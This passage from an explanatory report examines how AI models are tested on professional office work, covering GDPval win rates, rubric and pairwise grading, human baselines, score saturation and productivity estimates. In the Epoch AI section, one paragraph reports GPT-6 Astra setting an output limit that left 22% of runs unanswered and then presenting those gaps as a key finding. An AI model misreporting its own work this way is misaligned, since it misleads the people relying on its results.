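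The type of project, including the tools it requires, is therefore probably the largest factor. Length comes second, and the grading rule accounts for a few points at most. This ranking is rough because the tests differ in all three ways at once. Comparing short and long projects of the same type within the Remote Labor Index would separate the effect of length from that of type.

### An employer's own standard

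Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks were designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt, without human help.

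In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's staff graded AI models' work by hand, using rubrics based on what they expect of employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task.

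One serious failure came in a pilot experiment on other AI models, where GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't check the set-up could easily have believed it.

The second round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

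Fable 5.2 met far more of the criteria than GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither model completed any of the tasks to the required standard. The average shows how close the models came, and the fixed standard shows that a person would still have to check and repair all of their work. A buyer who saw only one of these results could badly misjudge how much time the models would save.

The way Epoch AI chooses tasks makes a zero more likely. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. If Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep falling short on the tasks that remain. A dozen or so tasks from one research organisation also can't represent office work in general. But an employer applies this standard to its own work, so the result is easier to act on than a win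 rate.

### What happens when people take the test

A rubric score can mislead without a human score to compare it with. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a Mercor study in which 12 licensed junior accountants, with about five and a half years of experience on average, completed four month-end closes. A month-end close is the process of finalising a company's books for the month. The tasks were simplified versions of those in APEX-Accounting, another Mercor test.

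The accountants scored about 37% on average, and their scores on individual tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but the model's perfect scores left no room for improvement.

The licensed accountants scored 37% on tasks that Mercor's experts had originally designed to defeat AI models, with requirements that are hard to spot and build on one another. The score therefore doesn't show that accountants would fail at most of a routine accounting job. Suppose seven of the ten figures in a table depend on the opening balance. An accountant who copied the wrong balance but did everything else correctly would lose credit for all seven and score 30%, though a manager would see only one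 mistake.

The task authors expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so the participants did slightly better than expected. They had no colleagues to ask and had never worked with the company's files. The study is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 is better at this kind of detailed, well-defined work. It is also far cheaper, at 21 cents per criterion met, against $10.35 for the accountants. But the study included only 12 people and four tasks, and the participants' 37% score isn't an estimate of how often accountants get their usual work right.

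Junior accountants scored 37% on an easier version of APEX-Accounting, so Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 61.8% on the main ranking doesn't mean that the model is about three-fifths as good as an accountant. GDPval avoids this misreading because each comparison includes a professional's work, though only one professional's.

### A test that combines both methods

Most deliverables contain some facts that a grader can check and some choices that call for judgment. AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis, grades the two separately. It has 91 tasks across four simulated multi-week projects. Agents have no internet access and must find information in Slack messages, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other business records.

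According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AI judges first mark each deliverable against a rubric. They then compare deliverables in pairs, judging which has the deeper and better-structured analysis and, separately, which looks more professional. A layout that impresses the judge can therefore raise the presentation rating without directly affecting the rubric marks.

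As in GDPval-AA, one judge from a panel of three decides each check or comparison. Each rubric check always goes to the same judge, so that judge's strictness applies to every model. But any favouritism on that check also affects every model, and no second judge can offset it.

The rubric judge receives the deliverable but not the source files. Its instructions are to check whether citations are present, specific and well formed, not whether the source supports them. The judge can catch a wrong figure if the criterion includes the correct one, but an invented citation could pass a criterion that only requires a citation.

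To put everything on one scale, Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into imaginary matches between models and combines them with the real comparisons in an Elo rating. As in GDPval-AA, it fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, which accounts for unreliable judges.

We can estimate how often judges are wrong from their verdicts alone. If a very strong model keeps losing one match in ten to very weak models, and its win rate doesn't rise as the opponents get worse, the losses are probably grading mistakes.

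Crowd-BT can estimate a separate reliability for each judge, but Artificial Analysis uses past verdicts to fit one value for each type of comparison. If judges find analysis harder to assess than presentation, the ratings can account for that, but they can't give less weight to the least reliable judge on the panel. The rubric part needs no correction at this stage because a program compares the two models' marks, although any mistakes the AI judges made in those marks remain.

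Putting the rubric results on the Elo scale loses one of their main benefits, which is showing how many checks a model met. The combined rating only shows how the model did against other models. A buyer who needs to know whether the work is complete should look at the rubric pass rate separately.

### Choosing a method

The best method depends on both the work and the decision that someone wants to make with the result.

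| Work or purpose | Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations, data entry, software with tests | Is it correct? | Known answer or automatic check | Rejecting a correct solution that the designers didn't expect |
| Work with a few essential facts, such as a contract review | Does it contain everything it must? | Rubric, all criteria met | Longer rubrics lower the score, and hedged answers may pass |
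| Improving a model or finding its weaknesses | What is missing? | Rubric, share of criteria met | Arbitrary weights, and one mistake that costs several criteria |
| Reports, slides and designs with many good solutions | Is the model's version better than a professional's? | Pairwise comparison by experts | High cost, and the better version may still be unusable |
| Frequent rankings of many models | Which model is ahead? | Pairwise comparison by AI judges, with experts checking a sample | Preferences that the judges share |
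| Handing a task over to AI | Would the client or employer accept the result? | Fixed standard, applied by people who would use the work | Different standards elsewhere, and no credit for near misses |
| Long projects that mix facts and judgment | Is it both accurate and well argued? | Rubric for the facts, pairwise comparison for the rest | A combined score can hide a weakness in one part |

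## What do the scores since 2025 show, and can the test still separate models?

OpenAI's published GDPval scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its launch posts for two stronger models, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, did not include a win rate.

### The first results

In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues listed win rates for four OpenAI models: 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure probably includes ties.

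The GDPval paper also states that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit the 47.6% win-or-tie rate. OpenAI wrote "just under half" in its launch post. The professionals won the other 52.4% of comparisons, so the paper may have swapped the two sides.

Patwardhan and colleagues described the rise across OpenAI's models as roughly linear. GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out about 15 months apart, and a line between their scores climbs about 1.8 points a month. The line passes through 32% in April 2025, when OpenAI released o4-mini and o3. o4-mini scored about three points below the line and o3 about three points above it. The fit is good, but the four models had only three release dates. The rise must also slow eventually, because at that pace the score would reach 100% in mid-2028.

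### Scores since the launch

All the scores in this table count ties as wins.

| Model | Published | Score | Graders | Tools and reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025, restated in December | 38.8% | Experts | Web search and a code tool, high effort |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | Experts | Newer ChatGPT tools, "heavy" effort |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | Probably experts | Tools not stated, "xhigh" effort |
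| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026, restated in March | 70.9% | Not stated | Tools not stated, "xhigh" effort |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not stated | Tools not stated, "xhigh" effort |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% | Not stated | Tools not stated, "xhigh" effort |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated | Tools not stated, "xhigh" effort |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% | Not stated | Tools not stated, "xhigh" effort |
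| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No win rate | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No win rate | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | No score known | | |

These scores don't form a single trend. The original trend line would have reached about 46% by December 2025, but GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9% that month. Experts graded both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but some of the jump may come from the newer model's better tools.

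GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, it also ran at a slightly higher effort setting. The extra effort alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since going from low to high effort had added at most 6.1 points to GPT-5's score. A change of graders could explain it, since GPT-5 also scored much higher in the Inspect Evals run, which used OpenAI's automated grader and different tools. OpenAI may well have kept using expert graders, but it didn't say so for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

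GPT-5.5 Pro scores 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.5 on GDPval, although OpenAI sells the Pro versions for the hardest work. The Pro version does better on web research (90.1% against 84.4% on BrowseComp) and on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test (39.6% against 35.4%). Its lower GDPval score could be chance, or graders may not have valued whatever the extra computation added. Counting ties as wins could also explain it, since that hid most of GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI didn't publish the share of clear wins for the later models, which might have separated the leaders better.

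### Why scores bunch up near the top

A win over the professional's work counts the same whether the model's work is slightly better or far better. Suppose one model beats the professional on 85 of 100 tasks, and a second model beats the professional on the same 85 plus three more. The second model's work must be better than the first's on those three tasks, but the first model's work could be better on all of the other 97, and the scores would still be 85% and 88%.

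That is an extreme case, but the Elo formula, which assumes that a single strength predicts every match, also shows why small gaps near the top can matter:

| Scores against the human work | How often the higher-scoring model would beat the other |
|---|---|
| 50% and 53% | 53% |
| 85% and 88% | 56% |
| 95% and 98% | 72% |

Grading errors compress the scores further. Suppose graders pick the wrong deliverable 10% of the time. A flawless model would then score only 90%, and measured scores of 85% and 88% would correspond to true win rates of about 94% and 97.5%. The published scores would differ by only three points, even though the weaker model's true loss rate would be two and a half times the stronger model's.

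If OpenAI still collects nine verdicts per task, a score near 85% has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.6 points. GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 could therefore be noise, but its 17.6-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large for that. Its 4.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is probably more than grading noise, but OpenAI didn't say which tools Claude had. So in April 2026, GDPval could still separate a leading model from one well behind, but it could not reliably rank the leaders.

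Newer models have even less room to raise their scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports GDPval-AA ratings instead of a win rate, with GPT-5.6 Sol 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Adding that lead to GPT-5.5's 84.9% would put Sol at about 96% against the human work. This estimate is probably too high, because AI judges have found much larger gaps between models than experts have. But if it is even roughly right, only a few percentage points would remain to separate Sol from every better model.

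### Does a stronger baseline remove the limit?

Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that GDPval has no "upper limit", because OpenAI could replace the human deliverables with work by increasingly strong models. If GPT-5.5's work became the baseline, an equally good model would score 50% and a better one could score well above that.

The change would also reduce the number of expert verdicts needed. Under the Elo formula, a verdict is most informative when both sides are equally likely to win. Measuring a model's strength to a given precision takes about twice as many verdicts at a win rate of 85% as at 50%, and about 6.5 times as many at 96%. Each verdict costs $86, which is a good reason to choose an opponent closer in strength.

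OpenAI already compares its models with one another this way. On a set of presentation tasks, human raters preferred GPT-5.4's slides to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time. The two models' GDPval scores, 83.0% and 70.9%, would predict 67%. The close match may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different, but it suggests people can still see a difference when both versions come from AI.

Without the human work, though, the score no longer measures how often a model beats a professional, which was GDPval's original question. The Elo formula can convert a 60% win rate against GPT-5.5 into an estimate of about 89% against the human work, using GPT-5.5's own result against that work. But the estimate assumes that a single scale fits both models and people, and each new baseline adds its own error. The score also depends on the baseline model's tendencies. If GPT-5.5 often leaves the assumptions out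 of its spreadsheets, a model that includes them will gain on many tasks at once, even if professionals always include them.

Replacing the baseline can't make the tasks harder. Once two models both produce a stage plot that is correct, complete and easy to read, a better model has little left to improve, and graders will call a tie or choose by taste. Experts already disagree more about strong models' work than about weak models' work. So although the win rate has no upper limit, the tasks and graders limit how well the test can separate models.

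A stronger human baseline would preserve more of the test's meaning. OpenAI could commission new deliverables from professionals who use AI, which Zeinali and colleagues found much harder for a model to match. Scores would again have room to rise, and they would still compare a model's work with what a client could get from a person. This would take substantial effort, because the professionals would have to redo all 220 tasks. OpenAI could also keep the original human deliverables in a small share of comparisons to link old and new scores directly.

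### Have developers trained for the test?

The gold subset's requests and reference files have been public since September 2025. There is no answer key to memorise, but a developer could pay professionals to produce excellent versions of the 220 deliverables and train a model on them, or write thousands of similar tasks for training. The developer could also reward the model for layouts that graders like. Models with web search might find other people's attempts. For BrowseComp, OpenAI blocked websites that contain the test's answers, but it described no such precaution for GDPval.

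Training can raise the score, as OpenAI's experimental version of GPT-5 showed. The company also put particular effort into GPT-5.4's spreadsheets, presentations and documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model's office skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". This is legitimate, since better spreadsheets are useful to clients and a test of office work should reward them. The score becomes misleading only if a model improves more on GDPval than on similar work outside it.

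OpenAI's other results give a mixed picture:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 70.9% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| OpenAI's internal investment banking tasks | 68.4% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | 59.5% | 56.0% | 60.0% |

The banking test consists of spreadsheet modeling tasks like those a junior analyst does. The tasks are internal to OpenAI, so the publication of GDPval's tasks can't explain the 19-point rise. The rise suggests that GPT-5.4 got better at making spreadsheets, although OpenAI could also have trained towards its own test. Scores on FinanceAgent, another finance test, hardly changed over the same period. The improvement may therefore cover a narrower range of work than GDPval's 44 occupations suggest, though one test is weak evidence.

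Claude's progress is also some evidence that rising scores don't come only from inside access to the test. OpenAI has the private tasks and the graders' written reasons, which would be valuable training material. Anthropic presumably has neither, yet its best score rose from 47.6% for Opus 4.1 to 80.3% for Opus 4.7. Training on the public tasks, which any developer can download, could still have contributed.

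OpenAI checked for this kind of problem in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drops don't measure contamination. But the new version separated the models again and showed that a perfect score on the old one left much untested.

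OpenAI could run a similar check on GDPval, because 1,100 of its 1,320 tasks are not in the public subset. Getting one expert verdict on each of these would cost about $95,000 per model and give a standard error of at most about 1.5 points. The public tasks are slightly harder on average, so the fairest check would compare gains on the two sets. If GPT-5 did equally well on both, and a newer model scored 45 points higher than GPT-5 on the public tasks but only 35 points higher on the private ones, the likely reason would be training on the public tasks. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

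OpenAI has not announced a revised GDPval. At launch, it planned to add more occupations, interactive tasks and less clearly specified requests. Its posts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 still describe the same 44 occupations. OpenAI seems to have kept using the test internally, since Mokski and Sarkar's study of business customers relied on GPT-5.6's gains on it.

In its public reporting, OpenAI has moved to tests that leave more room for scores to rise, such as Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Saturation would explain the switch, but OpenAI hasn't given a reason.

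GDPval's omission is most noticeable in the results tables for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI said the model probably marks the start of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GDPval is OpenAI's own comparison of models with people on such work.

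## What does a high win rate say about doing the job?

A professional who gives a task to a model still has to check the result, and may have to do the task themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a model could save once this extra work is counted. In their basic scenario, a professional asks the model once, reviews its deliverable, and does the whole task by hand if the deliverable isn't good enough.

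### Try, review, fix

Let M be the time the model takes, R the time for the review, H the time a human needs for the task and w the model's win rate. The professional always spends M + R. With probability 1 − w, the model's work falls short and the task takes another H:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

In the gold subset, experts take an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and its win rate in this analysis was 39%, so the expert would have to redo the other 61% of tasks. The expected time per task is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model.

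GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the human. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* quotes a similar claim OpenAI made at launch, that models were "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. OpenAI said this counted only the models' running time and API prices.

Using the model saves time only if the model's time plus the review time (M + R) is less than the win rate times the human's time (w × H), so the break-even win rate is (M + R) / H. For GPT-5 that is 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. Measured in dollars, it is about 24%, because a review costs $86 and the human's work costs $361.

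| | Win rate | Model alone | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| Invented model as fast as GPT-5 | 80% | 90× | 2.08× | 2.85× |

GPT-4o would have made the work slower. The invented model would cut the time to about 194 minutes. With a win rate of 100%, the task would still take 113.5 minutes, a 3.6-fold speed-up, and nearly all of that time would be review. A tenfold speed-up would require a 100% win rate and a review of no more than 36 minutes.

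In the last column, the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, which takes (M + R) / w on average. This assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, a second attempt would only add another review. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues note that a real user would improve the request after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

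### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time for GPT-5. The 18% comes from the experts' severity ratings, and the other new values are invented.

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1.12× |
| The professional redoes only unusable work, 18% of deliverables | 2.17× |
| Redoing a task takes half the usual time | 1.71× |
| A review takes 30 minutes | 1.44× |
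| Human work also needs a 109-minute review | 1.20× |
| A tenth of the model's winning deliverables need redoing too | 1.08× |
| Writing the request takes 30 minutes | 1.04× |
| The model fails more often on long tasks | 1.03× |

Accepting work that is usable but weaker than an expert's changes the estimated savings most. The original formula counts all such work as rejected, so it understates the savings for anyone who just needs something that works. But it also counts every winning deliverable as accepted, and some may have won only because the human's version was poor, which would overstate the savings.

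Redoing a task should usually take less time than doing it from scratch, because the professional has already read the files and can keep the good parts of the model's work. There are exceptions, such as a tangled spreadsheet that takes longer to repair than to rebuild.

The last row of the table reflects Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that win rates were highest on tasks that take people less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The published speed-ups use only the average win rate and the average time. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and GPT-5 wins 50% of them, while the other half take about 11.5 hours and it wins 28%. The averages are still 39% and 404 minutes, but the professional has to redo mostly long tasks, which removes nearly all the gain.

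The review time could be too high or too low. GDPval's graders had to read an unfamiliar request and at least two deliverables, whereas someone checking work they assigned already knows what they asked for. But the graders could also compare the model's work with a finished human version, which an ordinary user doesn't have, and that comparison makes a missing section easier to notice.

Reviewers also miss faults, and this formula counts the rework they skip as time saved. If the professional wrongly accepted a fifth of the deliverables that needed redoing, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.30, but about 12% of all deliverables would go out with faults that someone else has to deal with.

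Some of those faults could be very expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 2% of GPT-5's deliverables as catastrophic, and the formula gives a saving of $54 per task. If reviewers missed one in five of the catastrophic cases, one would get through in roughly every 270 tasks. An average loss of about $15,000 per missed case would cancel the saving. Professionals make disastrous mistakes too, so a fair comparison would count only those beyond the number professionals would have made.

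The published 1.12 is therefore probably too low for work where a usable draft is enough and errors do little harm, but it may be far too high for work where one missed error could make a client lose a lawsuit.

### When the request leaves things out

GDPval gives the model a complete request. At work, someone first has to find out what the client wants, and the formula for time saved doesn't count the time this takes. For GPT-5, spending 44 minutes writing the request would cancel out all the time saved.

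To test the effect of less complete requests, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts, and it had particular trouble working out the missing context.

The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results. It also doesn't show how much worse a professional would have done with the same short prompts. Some of the missing details were preferences that nobody could have guessed.

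A person doing the job, however, can ask for missing information. If the touring band's manager had written only that the band needed a stage plot, the audio technician could have phoned and learned that the drummer sings, but GDPval's models had to guess. The short prompts therefore test how well a model copes with missing information, not how well it notices the gap and asks the right person.

Professionals depend on other people to do their jobs. An accountant may need a colleague in another department to explain an odd payment, and may have to press for an answer. A client who sees the first draft often changes their mind about what they want. GDPval grades only the first draft, so it doesn't test whether a model can handle comments well or revise its work without breaking what already worked.

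Someone also has to be responsible for the result. In Yicai's *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and productivity, Catherine Li, who heads the risk consultancy Marsh in China, gives the example of a product manager. AI can take over the routine summaries and even offer a clear analysis, but the manager still has to decide whether to believe it and is responsible for that decision. The review in the formula is hard to shorten partly because the person responsible, such as a lawyer who signs a memo, has to know enough about the work to defend it.

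GDPval excludes tasks that need personal data or proprietary software, and these requirements also seem to limit AI's usefulness in practice. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate workers using a chatbot on tasks from across the US economy, and estimated the time saved at each step. Apart from things a chatbot inherently can't do, such as physical work, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy rules and proprietary systems.

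A large gain on self-contained tasks can therefore be a small gain on the whole job. Suppose such tasks fill 30% of someone's working hours and a model with an 80% win rate lets the person do them 2.08 times as fast. The person saves about 16% of their total working time. With GPT-5's speed-up of 1.12 times, they save about 3%.

### From verdicts to dollars

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali and colleagues convert GDPval comparisons into money. If the AI's deliverable wins or ties, it earns the task's dollar value, again based on the expert's time and the occupation's median wage. If it loses, it earns nothing. They then subtract the cost of running the AI. For example, a task that takes an expert four hours, in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour, is worth $160. If running the model costs $2, a win or tie has a net value of $158 and a loss costs $2.

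This measures the cost of someone's time, which may differ from what the work is worth to a client. If experts learned to do the same task in half the time, the measured value of an identical AI deliverable would also halve.

GLM 5.2 earned $74.19 per task on average and cost $1.92 to run, for a net value of $72.27. It saved 1.64 hours of expert time per task. Zeinali and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much value a model produces for the energy it uses. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, did better on that measure, producing 56% of GLM 5.2's net value with 23% of the energy.

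These figures leave out the time and cost of review. An average GDPval review takes 109 minutes and costs $86, while GLM 5.2 saved about 98 minutes and $72 per task. Reviewing every deliverable once at that rate would turn the saving into a small loss. This calculation is rough, because Zeinali and colleagues weighted tasks by the economic size of their sectors and occupations, and a reviewer could often be quicker. But it shows how much of the estimated value depends on trusting the output.

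When GLM 5.2 was compared with experts who used Claude, its net value fell by 70%, to about $22 per task, and its time saving fell by 65%, to about 34 minutes per task. The assisted experts worked faster, so each win was worth less, and the model also matched their work less often.

The assisted experts' times also offer a rough check on the try-review-fix formula. These experts used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI reported an 80.3% win rate on GDPval for Opus 4.7, counting ties. At that rate, the formula predicts that an expert would save about half their time, but the recorded times were only about 23% shorter.

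Different people did the assisted and unassisted work, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the two groups. The experts worked with Claude through a chat and could use it for only part of a task. They may have used some of the time they saved to improve the result, which would explain why their work was harder to match. A formula that counts only time would leave out that benefit.

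Zeinali and colleagues caution that comparing AI and expert deliverables shows their relative quality but doesn't establish "realized economic savings". They add that studies of actual workplaces could estimate the costs of review, coordination, liability and adoption.

### Do higher scores lead to more use?

OpenAI's study of its business customers, by Mokski and Sarkar, provides the most direct evidence. According to Newsroom America, weekly requests to frontier reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Frontier models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold. OpenAI released three families of frontier reasoning models during that period.

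Mokski and Sarkar concluded that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage", based on the 0.34 correlation between departments' GDPval gains and their usage growth. If they used the gold subset, each of the 19 departments had only about a dozen tasks on average. Scores based on so few tasks are noisy, which could hide a stronger relationship.

Newsroom America doesn't report whether experts or AI judges graded GPT-5.6's work for the study. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.6 gave only ratings from AI judges. If those judges also scored the work for this study, the correlation may partly reflect what AI judges rate highly, and it would be weaker evidence of what professionals prefer.

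Users are also giving AI longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to AI agents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Such tasks are longer than most in GDPval, where win rates were lowest on long tasks.

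More use doesn't necessarily mean more savings. Someone who asks four times before getting a usable spreadsheet sends more requests than someone who gets one on the first try. Johnston and colleagues also report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. They measured output in tokens, the chunks of text that models process, so the increase may include text that nobody needed.

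Wan and colleagues estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. Yet people made little use of Claude on 79% of the individual tasks with large predicted savings. Some may have used another company's model, and the predicted savings come from simulated workers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of what models can do goes unused.

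### High scores and small effects on productivity

So far, the effects on the economy look small. Yicai reports on a 2026 survey by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% of the executives saw no measurable effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

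National productivity statistics are hard to interpret. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard people and machines are worked grew only 0.2% over the year. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 with almost no growth in employment, so output per worker must have risen, but the article finds little evidence that AI was the reason.

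One explanation, which OpenAI cited when it introduced GDPval, is that productivity follows capability years later. Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom told Yicai that major technologies usually take more than ten years to affect the whole economy. In IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI labour economist Alex Martin-Richmond describes a "capability overhang", in which many people use the tools but are still learning to get the most out of them. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects no boom in the statistics until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building with it.

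Gains can also be large in a few companies but hard to see in economy-wide productivity. In Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that perhaps 10% of companies have found ways to use AI that clearly raise their productivity. Most have barely adopted it, and some are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to work out how to use it. He thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to US productivity since 2019. The overall gain would be about the same if a tenth of the economy became 5% more productive and the rest didn't change.

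The other explanation is that win rates overstate what models contribute because they leave out review, unclear requests and work that involves other people. These limits would persist unless models or workplaces changed. Frey expects AI's productivity gains to disappoint because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools mostly avoided. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that he found no sign of an "AI miracle" in the 2024 and 2025 data, and that US productivity growth slowed in 2026.

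The timing of the scores weakens this second explanation, at least for the years before 2026. By the try-review-fix formula, handing whole tasks to GPT-4o in 2024 would have wasted time. OpenAI's models only passed the break-even point in 2025, and GPT-5 would have saved only 11% of the time on suitable tasks. Models first scored 70% or more in December 2025. Most of the three years that the executives were asked about came before that, so GDPval's results would have led us to expect a small effect.

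The slowdown in 2026 is harder to reconcile with high scores, although a few months of national data can reflect many things besides AI. Still, many users in a 2025 OpenAI survey said that AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI survey shows major productivity surge among customers*. These are the users' own estimates, though, and saved time raises productivity only if someone puts it to use.

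A model that won every GDPval comparison would have shown only that it can produce good first drafts from complete instructions. Some forecasts nevertheless use win rates to predict automation of the whole economy. *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends a line through the best models' GDPval scores, although it has only three data points. Win rates have risen quickly since then, so the direction of the forecast was right.

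Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be a huge change.

Companies could help test the two explanations by measuring the total time from assignment to accepted result, including briefing, review and corrections, with and without AI. If that time fell sharply once teams had reorganised around the newer models, delayed adoption would explain much of the gap. If it barely fell even in experienced teams, the limits would lie in the parts of the work that GDPval leaves out.
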